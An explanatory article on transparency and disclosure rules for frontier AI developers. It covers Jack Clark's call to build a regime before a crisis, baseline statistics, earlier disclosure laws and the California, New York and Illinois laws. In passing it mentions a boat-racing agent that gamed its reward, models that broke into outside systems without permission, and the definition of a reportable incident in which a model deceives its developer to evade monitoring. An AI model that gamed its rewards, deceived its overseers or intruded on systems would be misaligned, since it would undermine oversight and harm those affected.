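# Transparency rules for frontier AI developers: building them before a crisis and publishing data on real use

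## What is a transparency regime for frontier AI developers, and who proposed building one before a crisis?

A transparency regime for frontier AI developers is a standing set of duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models. It sets out what they must disclose, to whom and when, and how someone checks that it is true. Companies listed on a stock exchange already have similar duties. They publish accounts on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a problem, and an outside auditor examines them.

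AI developers already publish a lot about their models, much of it voluntarily, and California and New York have enacted laws requiring some of these disclosures. Supporters of a transparency regime want to go further, with disclosure requirements that take effect before a serious incident and cover what happens when people use the systems, as well as the tests companies run before launch. Jack Clark made the case most bluntly in an October 2025 speech, which he published in issue 431 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2025). Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he was asking for rules that would bind his own company. He knows better than most people what such a company could disclose, but Anthropic also has an interest in which rules it gets.

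The underlying problem is an imbalance of knowledge. In a June 2026 podcast interview, published by The Transcript Desk as *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, Clark said that by default the companies building the technology understand it, while everyone else only gets to interact with the models.

### The companies and their documents

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic are the usual examples. Laws tend to define the category by the computing power used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, suggested requiring both more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either over $500 million a year in revenue from AI or over $1 billion a year in spending on AI research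 and development. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. One practical advantage is that a duty on the company can cover a model it never sells.

Such models matter because of internal deployment, which is a company's use of its own model, often before public release. Clark said in the June 2026 interview that Anthropic's engineers were writing about eight times as much code as they had between 2021 and 2024, and that some colleagues no longer program at all but instead give instructions to many Claude agents. Outsiders learn of this internal use only if the company tells them, and a rule that applies only when a model goes on sale would not cover it.

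Most of what developers now publish appears in safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework explains how a company assesses and limits severe risks from its models in general. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. A system card describes one model's capabilities, test results and safeguards. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic launched shortly before Clark's speech, reported a jump in signs of "situational awareness", with the model sometimes behaving as though it knew it was a tool.

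Much of the testing behind these documents looks for misalignment, in which an AI system pursues ends that its developer or user did not intend. Clark gives an example from 2016, when he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, were at OpenAI and described a program being trained to steer a boat in a racing video game. Its makers wanted it to race but rewarded it for points. The program learned to score by driving through a high-score barrel in the middle of the course, turning hard, hitting some walls, catching fire and going round to the barrel again. It repeated this endlessly and never finished the race.

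### Before release and during use

Safety frameworks and system cards rest mainly on plans and tests from before a model's public release, while deployment data comes from real use. For its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), for example, Anthropic sampled use of Claude finely enough to show hourly patterns and labelled the output of each conversation. It reported results separately for ordinary chat, for its Cowork product and for the programming interface through which other companies' software calls the model. It also added a survey, begun in April 2026, because the usage records could not show how people thought AI was changing their work.

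Pre-release tests and deployment data can't substitute for each other. A test covers only what someone thought to check. It can show that a model replies safely to a scripted message about self-harm, but not how many people send such messages in a week or whether bookkeepers have started handing half their tasks to the model. Deployment data becomes available only after people are exposed to whatever the model does, and it is partly information about those people.

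Most existing disclosure and most of the proposals cover the period before release, though the boundary between pre-release and real use is sometimes blurry. Accident reports come from real use, even though the categories of accident are written down beforehand, and a developer can test a model again after launch.

### Four choices

Anyone designing a regime has to decide what developers disclose, who receives it, when they receive it, and who checks it.

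Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, made an early, detailed proposal for what developers should report and to whom. Developers would tell only government about training runs, where a model is in use, and usage trends and statistics. They would share safety test results, incidents, "near misses" (harms that did not materialise), evidence of dangerous capabilities and descriptions of safeguards with government, other developers and independent experts in universities and civil society. This split keeps commercial secrets from competitors. Developers have a reason to join because only those that contribute reports can read other developers' reports. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that some information fits both categories. A new technique for aligning a model, for example, is both a safeguard and a commercial capability.

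The scheme does not include the general public among the recipients, so officials could read statistics on how people use a model, but newspapers and trade unions could not. That is reasonable if the purpose is to help governments manage severe risks, where publication might help criminals, but it is a poor design for letting the public judge what AI is doing to jobs. Recipients can also differ by item. Anthropic's 2026 framework would make safety frameworks, system cards and periodic risk reports public, with redactions, but would send incident reports to a government agency and exempt them from public records laws.

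Kolt and colleagues asked, but did not settle, whether developers should disclose on a schedule, such as a set number of weeks before or after release, or on crossing some threshold of capability or risk, which is harder to define. Anthropic's 2026 proposal mixes triggers, requiring a system card when a sufficiently new or less guarded model goes on general release, a risk report at least every six months, and an incident report within 15 days of discovery. The six-monthly report would also cover substantially riskier models that the developer uses only internally, so it would include some of the models that release-based rules miss. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a document about how projects to build human-level AI might be supervised under a US–China agreement, would set the delay separately for each audience, with some observers getting access to data centres in real time.

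Checking companies' disclosures is the least developed part of a transparency regime. In the weakest version, a company certifies its own compliance and the law punishes lying. Anthropic's 2026 framework adds an independent evaluator, who would read the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models, and publish a review stating whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they disagreed with the company's conclusions. Anthropic acknowledges in the framework that a mature supply of such evaluators does not exist. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's governance proposal of the same year has a similar gap, because it specifies how state law would be displaced far more fully than it specifies the measurement methods, thresholds and assessing bodies on which the rest depends.

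Access alone doesn't make an evaluator independent either, because an evaluator can learn a great deal and still be able to tell the public little. *Total research transparency would be nice* is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who had just run a long project to inform the public about AI companies' control over their systems. It complains that outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, must justify in advance each piece of information they want to share publicly.

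### The proposals of 2024 and 2025

Kolt and colleagues wrote in 2024, when reporting rested mostly on voluntary promises, and they designed their proposal to work as either a voluntary or a compulsory scheme. Much of the paper concerns why companies would resist: leaked trade secrets, damaged reputations, lawsuits, and the fear of reporting when a competitor does not. They also raised the possibility that a duty to disclose safety tests might discourage some developers from testing rigorously. Their remedies for a voluntary scheme include anonymous reports and a deposit that each developer pays upfront and gets back gradually for taking part in good faith. For a legal regime, they proposed protection from liability arising from the reports and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

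In October that year, Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, set out a shorter list in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They had disagreed about SB 1047, a contested AI safety bill that California's governor had just vetoed. But they agreed that nobody knew how fast AI would advance, and that the largest companies, which now rarely published their leading research, knew much more than the public. They argued that a badly informed public might pass harmful laws or fail to act when necessary, and that disclosure reduces both dangers and costs less than most regulation. This argument doesn't depend on AI being especially dangerous, which is probably why they could write the article together.

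They asked for four things:

- A developer should tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, though not how it achieved it. A federal body could make the announcement without naming the company.
- Developers should publish the goals and principles they train a model to follow, so that users can tell an intended behaviour from a fault.
- Developers should publish their safety cases, meaning their arguments that a model will behave as intended or at least won't cause a catastrophe. Outsiders could criticise these, but no regulator would have to approve them.
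- The law should protect employees who report violations or extreme risks.

Support widened during 2025. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* described a growing coalition for transparency that included Ball, Kokotajlo and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In June, an expert group led by Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues (2025) considered transparency rules for California in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

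Anthropic, itself a developer, then offered its own draft in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, published in July 2025. The company argued that agreed safety standards might take years to develop and that disclosure could serve in the meantime. It wanted a law partly to prevent developers from withdrawing their voluntary disclosures as models grew more powerful. It floated size thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion in research or capital spending.

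The accompanying two-page text, Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, would have required large developers to publish a safety framework and a system card for each new model, and to certify that they were following their safety framework. They could have redacted trade secrets and dangerous details if they identified and justified the omissions. Lying about compliance would have been illegal, which would also have triggered existing whistleblower protections. The attorney general could have sought civil penalties, with companies given 30 days to correct a violation. The proposal covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and significant harm from models acting against the intentions of their developers and users. It did not require developers to publish data on real use.

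### Clark's speech

Three months later Clark gave a speech called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley. He spent much of it explaining why AI frightens him. He argued that developers grow AI systems more than they design them, so each larger system has properties nobody chose, and that AI tools had begun to help develop their successors. He also said that the argument about AI was moving from insiders to the public, and that insiders should spend less time pressing their own theories of catastrophe and more time listening to labour groups, social groups and religious leaders.

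So he listed demands he wanted the public to make of companies like his. People anxious about employment should "force us to share economic data." Those worried about mental health and child safety should force the companies to "monitor for this on our platforms and share data," and those worried about misaligned AI should "force us to publish details on this." These demands start from what people fear, whereas earlier proposals started from what specialists considered catastrophic. At least the demands about jobs, mental health and children also require deployment data, since no test before release could satisfy them.

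At the end of his speech, Clark said "There will surely be some crisis," and he wanted policy ideas to be ready for it, along with a "pre-existing transparency regime" whose builders had listened to the public and answered its concerns. He had said earlier that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". Together, the remarks suggest that a crisis will make much stronger rules possible, but that it is unclear how much anyone will know when drafting them. Clark was making a forecast, and he didn't say what kind of crisis to expect or when. There is also a narrower argument for preparing early that doesn't depend on a crisis. Anthropic says it set up its labour market measurements before meaningful effects had appeared so that later findings would identify disruption more reliably than an analysis after the fact.

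Clark's comments in the June 2026 interview suggest why he would force even a willing company to disclose information. Joe Weisenthal, one of the hosts, asked whether a small and rather unrepresentative group of San Francisco researchers should decide what the public hears. Clark said he did not want them to be the only ones deciding. He said the public, policymakers and economists should be able to argue for what information a frontier developer releases, and that the law should eventually require developers to release it.

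The speech lists subjects for disclosure but sets no size threshold or schedule. It also doesn't say who would check compliance, or separate what the public should see from what a regulator should see. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, responded by accusing Anthropic of stoking fear to get regulation that suited it.

Anthropic's position has since changed, though not quite in the direction Clark set out. In June 2026, the company wrote in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and called for government power to block or deter dangerous releases. The developer obligations in the accompanying framework cover biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control (which includes misalignment) and automated research. Developers would not have to report on risks to employment, mental health or child safety.

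## Why build it before a serious incident rather than after?

The case for acting early rests on three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that nobody can tell something has changed without records from before the change. The second is that legislators write bad laws in a crisis. The third is that reporting routines, and the trust that makes them useful, take years to develop. You can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

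### The evidence dilemma

The 2025 report for California by Chayes and colleagues takes the term "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report on AI safety by a group of 96 experts led by Yoshua Bengio. Governments that act on thin evidence may choose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for better evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities may leave people unprotected or make it impossible to limit the damage.

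*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others for the Carnegie Endowment, puts more weight on the danger that premature rules become entrenched. It also reports that by November 2026 models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. A serious cyber incident may therefore already have happened, in which case acting early now means acting before a larger one. The two reports are not independent, because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the first and helped write the second. He has since joined Anthropic.

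Both reports recommend early rules meant mainly to produce evidence. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose what they do, so that officials can check it and write better rules later. A mistaken disclosure rule creates some needless paperwork and may leak some secrets, but it is usually less harmful than a mistaken ban.

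The historical cases that Chayes and colleagues chose mostly show the harm done by waiting. In the 1950s researchers found strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research supported this. The companies paid for public statements that stressed doubt, and the first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Oil companies behaved similarly. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. In both industries the companies knew more than the public, as frontier AI developers do, though Chayes and colleagues say they aren't accusing these developers of the same motives.

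But the tobacco case also shows a risk of making rules early. The 1966 label was a disclosure rule. The companies lobbied for its weak wording, and weak federal regulation then displaced stronger efforts by the states. A poor early rule may have been worse than leaving a gap for some state to fill.

The internet is a weaker example. A 1976 article documented 339 computer crimes from 1974 and explained why existing operating systems were so hard to secure. The network still kept conventions suited to a small group of trusted users. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program to count the machines on the internet. It spread out of his control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Researchers had identified the weaknesses long before, so more disclosure probably wouldn't have helped. The incident better illustrates how hard it is to change a design once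 everyone depends on it.

Chayes and colleagues also briefly describe pesticides, building codes and seat belts as examples of regulation that worked. US regulators re-evaluate pesticides as the science improves, which partly answers the worry about entrenchment. Seat belts show that agreement can come slowly even when the remedy is simple. Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959, and the federal government required belts in new cars from 1968, but in a 1984 poll 65% of Americans still opposed mandatory seat belt laws. None of the cases is mainly about a rule that came too early and failed, so they don't show how often that happens.

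### What a baseline can show

Suppose a developer receives an average of 20 complaints a month that its chatbot gave someone dangerous medical advice. The count will vary even if the product and its users stay the same. If complaints arrive independently and at a steady rate, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) is the square root of the average. Here that is about 4.5, so months with 16 or 24 complaints are unremarkable.

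Now suppose the developer releases a new model and receives 32 complaints the next month. That is 12 above the average of 20, or about 2.7 standard deviations. By chance alone, a month with 32 or more would occur less than 1% of the time, or about once in ten years, so somebody should investigate. But if the developer began counting only after the release, we couldn't tell whether 32 was a sharp rise, an ordinary month or a drop from 50.

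One earlier month isn't enough for comparison, because chance affects that month's count too. If the only earlier figure is 20 complaints in a single month, a rise to 32 is about 1.7 standard deviations, and a careful analyst wouldn't make much of it. With a year of earlier months averaging 20, the same rise is about 2.5 standard deviations. Most of the benefit of having earlier data therefore comes within a year of starting to count.

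The calculation assumes that the number of users stays the same. If it grew by 60% between the baseline and the new release, you would expect 32 complaints at the old rate. So a developer would have to publish the number of users or conversations alongside the complaints. News coverage is harder to adjust for. After a widely reported death, people complain about answers they would previously have ignored, so the count rises even if the model's behavior hasn't changed. A baseline can show that something changed, but finding the cause takes other evidence, such as a comparison with a developer that released nothing that month.

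After an incident, an investigator can sometimes go back through the developer's logs, but developers delete some conversations to protect privacy, and nobody may have sorted the old complaints into useful categories. A company that counts afterwards also knows which definition would make the rise look smaller, so it has a motive to choose that one unless a rule has fixed the definition in advance.

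The argument for having baseline data before an incident is strongest for things that happen often, such as complaints, or employers handing a type of work to AI. It is much weaker for catastrophes so rare that the normal monthly count is zero, since nobody needs earlier figures to notice the first epidemic that someone started with AI's help. The argument therefore supports publishing deployment data on the public worries Clark listed more than it supports the reports on catastrophic risk that most legislators have focused on.

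### Laws that followed disasters

The usual worry about legislating in a crisis is that lawmakers will rush and get the law wrong. Congress passed three of the best-known American disclosure laws after disasters, and they give some idea of how justified that worry is.

The stock market crashed in October 1929, and in May 1933 Congress passed the Securities Act, which requires companies to publish their accounts and other important facts before selling securities to the public. After an earlier draft proved unsatisfactory, a few drafters wrote the core of the House bill in days. Although critics of crisis legislation fear this kind of haste, the drafters borrowed heavily from British company law, which had long required similar information from companies selling shares, and American states had regulated such sales since Kansas began in 1911. Congress softened the liability rules in 1934, when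 it also created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but the basic duty to disclose remains in force.

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The following August a leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital. Congress responded in October 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the chemicals that industrial plants release each year. Legislators could copy right-to-know laws that New Jersey and other states already had. Other parts of the Act deal with emergencies, but the inventory's annual totals of routine releases would not have warned anyone about Bhopal, where the gas escaped in one night. The disaster mainly gave Congress a reason to create an inventory that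 campaigners already wanted.

Critics of crisis legislation often cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. WorldCom, a telecoms company, admitted in June 2002 that it had misstated its accounts by billions of dollars. President George W. Bush signed the Act on 30 July. It set up a board to oversee auditors, made executives certify their companies' accounts and required companies to report on their internal financial controls.

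Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, attacked the Act in a 2005 article, *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*. She looked at four provisions: independent audit committees, limits on the other services that auditors could sell to clients, a ban on most company loans to executives, and the certification of accounts. She found little support in existing research that these would do much good, and little sign that Congress had considered the research. Reformers had already been promoting these ideas for years when the scandals created an opening to pass them.

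This finding is awkward for Clark, who wants policy ideas to be ready for the next crisis. A proposal can go untested for years and then pass in a few weeks. The problem is smaller for a regime that already operates, because the people running it will have found some of its faults. Romano also mainly criticised rules about how companies organise themselves, and only one of them, the certification of accounts, comes close to a duty to disclose.

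John Coates, of Harvard Law School, defended the Act in *The Goals and Promise of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2007). He expected investors to benefit from more reliable accounts and a lower risk of fraud. He conceded that regulators had applied the rule on internal controls too aggressively, though the costs were already falling. He wanted regulators to apply the law better rather than Congress to repeal it. The SEC had estimated that compliance would cost each company about $91,000 a year, but a survey by Financial Executives International, a trade body, found an average first-year cost of over $4 million among the mostly large companies that replied. In 2007 regulators adopted a lighter auditing standard.

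Coates makes a good case that governments can repair a hurried law, but that doesn't really answer Romano's complaint that Congress had little idea whether these provisions would work. It's also hard to tell how much good the Act did, because it applied to almost every listed company at once and left few others to compare them with.

This history suggests that drafters do better when they can copy something that already works, as they could in 1933 and 1986, which is a decent argument for starting a modest regime early. I don't think it shows that crisis laws are generally bad. Drafters of AI laws may also be copying existing ones. Thezvi's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte, as essentially a federal version of the California and New York laws.

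The same history also counts against the proposal. Congress passed none of these laws until investors had lost their savings or people had died, even though the ideas were available beforehand. Many durable disclosure laws have needed a crisis to pass, and a broad AI regime may need one too. California and New York show that legislators can act without a catastrophe, but their laws mostly cover catastrophic risks and leave out most of what Clark asked for. Three famous laws are also a poor sample, because people remember them for having lasted. A proper test would include crisis laws that failed and disclosure rules that passed in calm years.

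A crisis doesn't reliably produce transparency. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes how American officials reacted as AI models began attacking outside systems in 2026. They considered restricting open-source models, limited the most capable models to trusted partners, and shifted control over AI policy towards the intelligence agencies. Leicht calls some of these moves "mad executive scrambles" and says officials often half reverse them, though some part usually remains. This is one commentator's reading, but most of the moves he lists would leave the public knowing less.

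### Routines and trust

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, make the fullest argument about preparation time in *Radical Optionality* (2026). They point out that governments need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share information, and draft flexible legal powers. A government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably have missed its chance to respond proportionately. Amodei has similarly complained that a "slow and rickety policy apparatus" is facing risks that compound quickly.

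The argument for building transparency rules before a serious incident rests more on assertion than on evidence, but older laws are consistent with it because reporting began long after they passed. Industrial plants filed their first reports to the Toxics Release Inventory in July 1988, 20 months after the Act that created it became law. Large listed companies began reporting on their internal controls more than two years after Sarbanes-Oxley became law.

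California provides more direct evidence. Its governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and in November 2026 Ziosi and her co-authors were still advising on which companies the state should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also thought California needed more people able to evaluate models. Fourteen months is a short time for a new law, but developers can replace their best models more than once in that period.

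The point about trust is plausible but harder to test. An official who has read a year of ordinary reports has some idea of what an unusual one looks like and knows whom to call about it. A developer that has reported small problems without being harmed has a reason to report a big one. If the first report comes after people have been hurt, the company's lawyers will want the report to say as little as possible. But regular contact can also make officials too comfortable with the companies they oversee, and after a year of routine reports they may stop reading them. It's too early to say which effect will be larger with AI developers.

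Without a regime, dealing with a serious incident falls mostly to the courts. Chayes and colleagues note that prosecutors convicted Morris under a 1986 computer fraud law, but the weaknesses he exposed remained. Lawsuits eventually made the tobacco companies' documents public, but decades after people needed them.

### Rules that measure the wrong things

Legislators who don't yet understand a harm may require companies to measure the wrong things, and then everyone is stuck with those requirements. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act, which Congress passed in 1992 to deal with home taping. Personal computers made the law mostly obsolete almost at once.

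SB 1047, the vetoed California AI bill, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. As Ball and Ramakrishnan explain, around the time of the veto in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that did better the more computing power it used while answering a question. The smaller o1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but it almost certainly fell outside the bill because legislators had based the threshold on the computing power used in training.

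The same could happen to a reporting form. If officials had designed one in 2023, when most people used AI through a chat window, it might have had boxes for false answers and offensive replies but none for a model that breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in 2026.

Dean Ball worries about this kind of entrenchment more generally. When Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked how he could have serious concerns about AI and still oppose most attempts to govern it, Ball said his big concern was that society would lock itself into a suboptimal arrangement. He wants governments to wait for harm before acting on some subjects, but to act quickly on others.

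In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball opposes almost all AI regulation, including new laws on algorithmic discrimination, addiction and pricing. He is strongly against rules or taxes to address AI's effect on jobs, because he sees no problem there today. When a reader pressed him on this at Hyperdimensional, he said he was much less certain about labour, but thought it imprudent to design a solution to a problem that might not exist and that nobody understood.

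Ball's *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (April 2026) rejects both a licensing system and leaving the industry alone. He wants rules now on catastrophic misuse of AI, such as cyberattacks on hospitals or the development of biological weapons. He argues that if a criminal used one of Anthropic's models to do $5 trillion of damage, the company, which he values at $800 billion, could not pay for it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. He also expects the national security agencies to "go nuts" once they grasp what frontier AI can do, and to try to keep it for themselves. He wants private institutions to stand between the state and the developers before that happens.

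On catastrophic risk, Ball accepts a version of the claim that governments regulate badly in a crisis, and draws the same conclusion as Clark about timing. One of his readers at Hyperdimensional asked why this shouldn't apply to jobs as well. If a security scare would produce bad policy from the right, a wave of layoffs would probably produce bad policy from the left, so it makes sense to work out the options beforehand. I find this convincing up to a point. Ball objects to solutions for a problem that nobody understands, but publishing data on how employers use AI would be a way to find out whether there is a problem. He and Ramakrishnan made a similar point about frontier AI in 2025, when they wrote that regulation's main task, at least for now, was arguably to reduce uncertainty.

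*Radical Optionality* tries to take both dangers seriously. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but to build the knowledge and powers they would need if it became necessary. Their proposed measures include reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, government testing of models before release, and definitions that officials can update more quickly than a statute. They support almost unlimited spending on this. Even if a measure had a 95% chance of achieving nothing, they think the remaining 5% would justify the cost.

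This argument depends on a real possibility that within ten years AI will change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which they assume without argument. They also say that their measures would barely burden companies or slow innovation, without showing it in detail. Ball's fear of the security agencies is a problem for them too, because a government that knows exactly what each developer has built is better placed both to regulate it sensibly and to seize it. Publishing information, where that is safe, gives the state less of an advantage than reporting it only to officials.

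Flexible definitions also make it harder to keep a baseline. If officials change what counts as a complaint in March, nobody can compare April with January. Statisticians deal with this by overlapping the old and new measures. Before the US government switched to a redesigned monthly employment survey in 1994, it ran the new version beside the old one for about a year and a half, so analysts could see how much of any change came from the new questions. AI developers could do the same for a few months whenever a definition changed, though they would have to count some things twice. Legislators could also use an idea Romano later proposed for financial laws passed in a crisis, and let the reporting duties expire after a few years unless legislators vote to renew them.

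## What do current laws make developers disclose?

Three American states have enacted disclosure laws for frontier developers. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the country. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, but SB 315's most unusual duty, an annual independent audit, begins in 2028. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

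The California, New York and Illinois laws overlap so much that a developer can mostly write one set of documents for all three, and a company that meets the shortest deadline for reporting incidents meets them all. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, California and New York require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. Lawyers disagree about how uniform the laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three laws as a de facto national standard. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), written before Illinois acted, calls New York's version another unique state standard and points to its shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

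The EU's rules differ more. The last column of the table combines the AI Act with its Code of Practice, a set of detailed commitments that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
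| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties |
| Revenue line for full duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Public documents | Safety framework; transparency report for each new model | As California, plus a list of registered developers | As New York, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report | Summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where needed |
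| Confidential reports | Internal deployment risks, normally every three months; incidents | As California | As California | Technical documentation on request; full safety documents; incidents |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
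| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff; anonymous internal channel | No section in the Act | As California | EU whistleblower directive, from August 2026 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year | No annual audit; the Code expects outside evaluators in most cases |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

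### Who has to disclose

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

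Most of the duties fall on large developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish only a short report with each new model, listing details such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But under all three laws, the attorney general can seek penalties only from large developers for breaking these duties. A well-funded start-up that trains an enormous model before it has much revenue must therefore report a critical safety incident, but the laws set no fine if it doesn't.

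Catastrophic risk is narrowly defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

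Developers must report critical safety incidents. One is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), also counts if it causes death or injury. The only incident they must report before anyone is harmed is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

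### What Californians can read and what only the state can

A large developer in California must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it watches for, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects model weights and how it handles risks from internal deployment. The law lets the developer decide where to set the thresholds and how strong to make the safeguards. The developer must then follow its own framework, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't.

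The developer can also change the document at any time, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore openly weaken a commitment it finds inconvenient. The law punishes companies for breaking their commitments but lets them make weak ones, which leaves readers to notice when a commitment is weak.

With each new or substantially modified model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part. It can put these in a system card. It may redact trade secrets, security details and anything that could endanger the public, but it must explain the type of redaction and keep the unredacted text for five years. The statute gives readers no procedure for challenging a redaction.

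California also receives some information in confidence. Every three months, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It can choose "another reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing, whereas under the New York and Illinois laws it needs officials' agreement. Incident reports and employees' reports to the attorney general are also confidential, and all of this material is exempt from California's public records law. The office can share incident reports with the legislature, the governor or federal agencies.

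Suppose a large developer finishes training a model in January, gives it to its own researchers in February and starts selling it in September. SB 53 doesn't require the company to tell the public anything about the model before September, because a company "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party. Before then, the Office of Emergency Services would probably get two summaries of the company's assessments of the risks from internal deployment, but not the assessments themselves. If the model deceived the company in May in the way the law describes, the company would have to tell the office within 15 days of discovering it. The company would publish a system card in September, and the public would perhaps see an anonymized mention of the deception in a state report the next year.

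Amendments to the bill removed the risk assessments for internally used models from the public disclosures, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Other amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

A detailed account of how a model got around its controls could help someone repeat the method, which is a decent argument for keeping incident reports private at first. The argument is weaker for a general summary of how a company manages risks from its own use of its models, because the developer could redact the dangerous parts, as it already can with a system card.

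SB 53 requires annual reports that are meant to make up for some of this secrecy. From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. Aggregation works well with thousands of cases, but only a few companies train models this large. If the office received four reports from three companies, almost any detail might reveal which company had sent which report. The office's first annual report may therefore contain little more than a count, and if the count is zero, readers won't know whether there were no incidents or nobody reported them.

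### Faster reports in New York

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires most of the same public documents as California's law and uses most of the same definitions, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The 72 hours also start earlier, when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it hasn't reached a conclusion. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident, so a company could argue that they hadn't started because it was still investigating.

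New York also created a dedicated office inside its Department of Financial Services and makes large developers pay for it. They must file a statement naming their main owners and contacts, and renew it every two years. A developer that operates a frontier model in the state without a current statement can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company of this size. The office will still have a list of the companies it oversees, which it will publish.

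New York dropped or narrowed some requirements to bring its Act closer to California's law. The National Law Review summarised an earlier version in which reportable incidents included theft of model weights, critical failures of a model's controls and unauthorised use. Under the final text, theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury or meets one of the other definitions of an incident. The earlier version also banned retaliation against employees who reported serious risks. The final Act has no such section, so employees have to rely on the state's general labour law.

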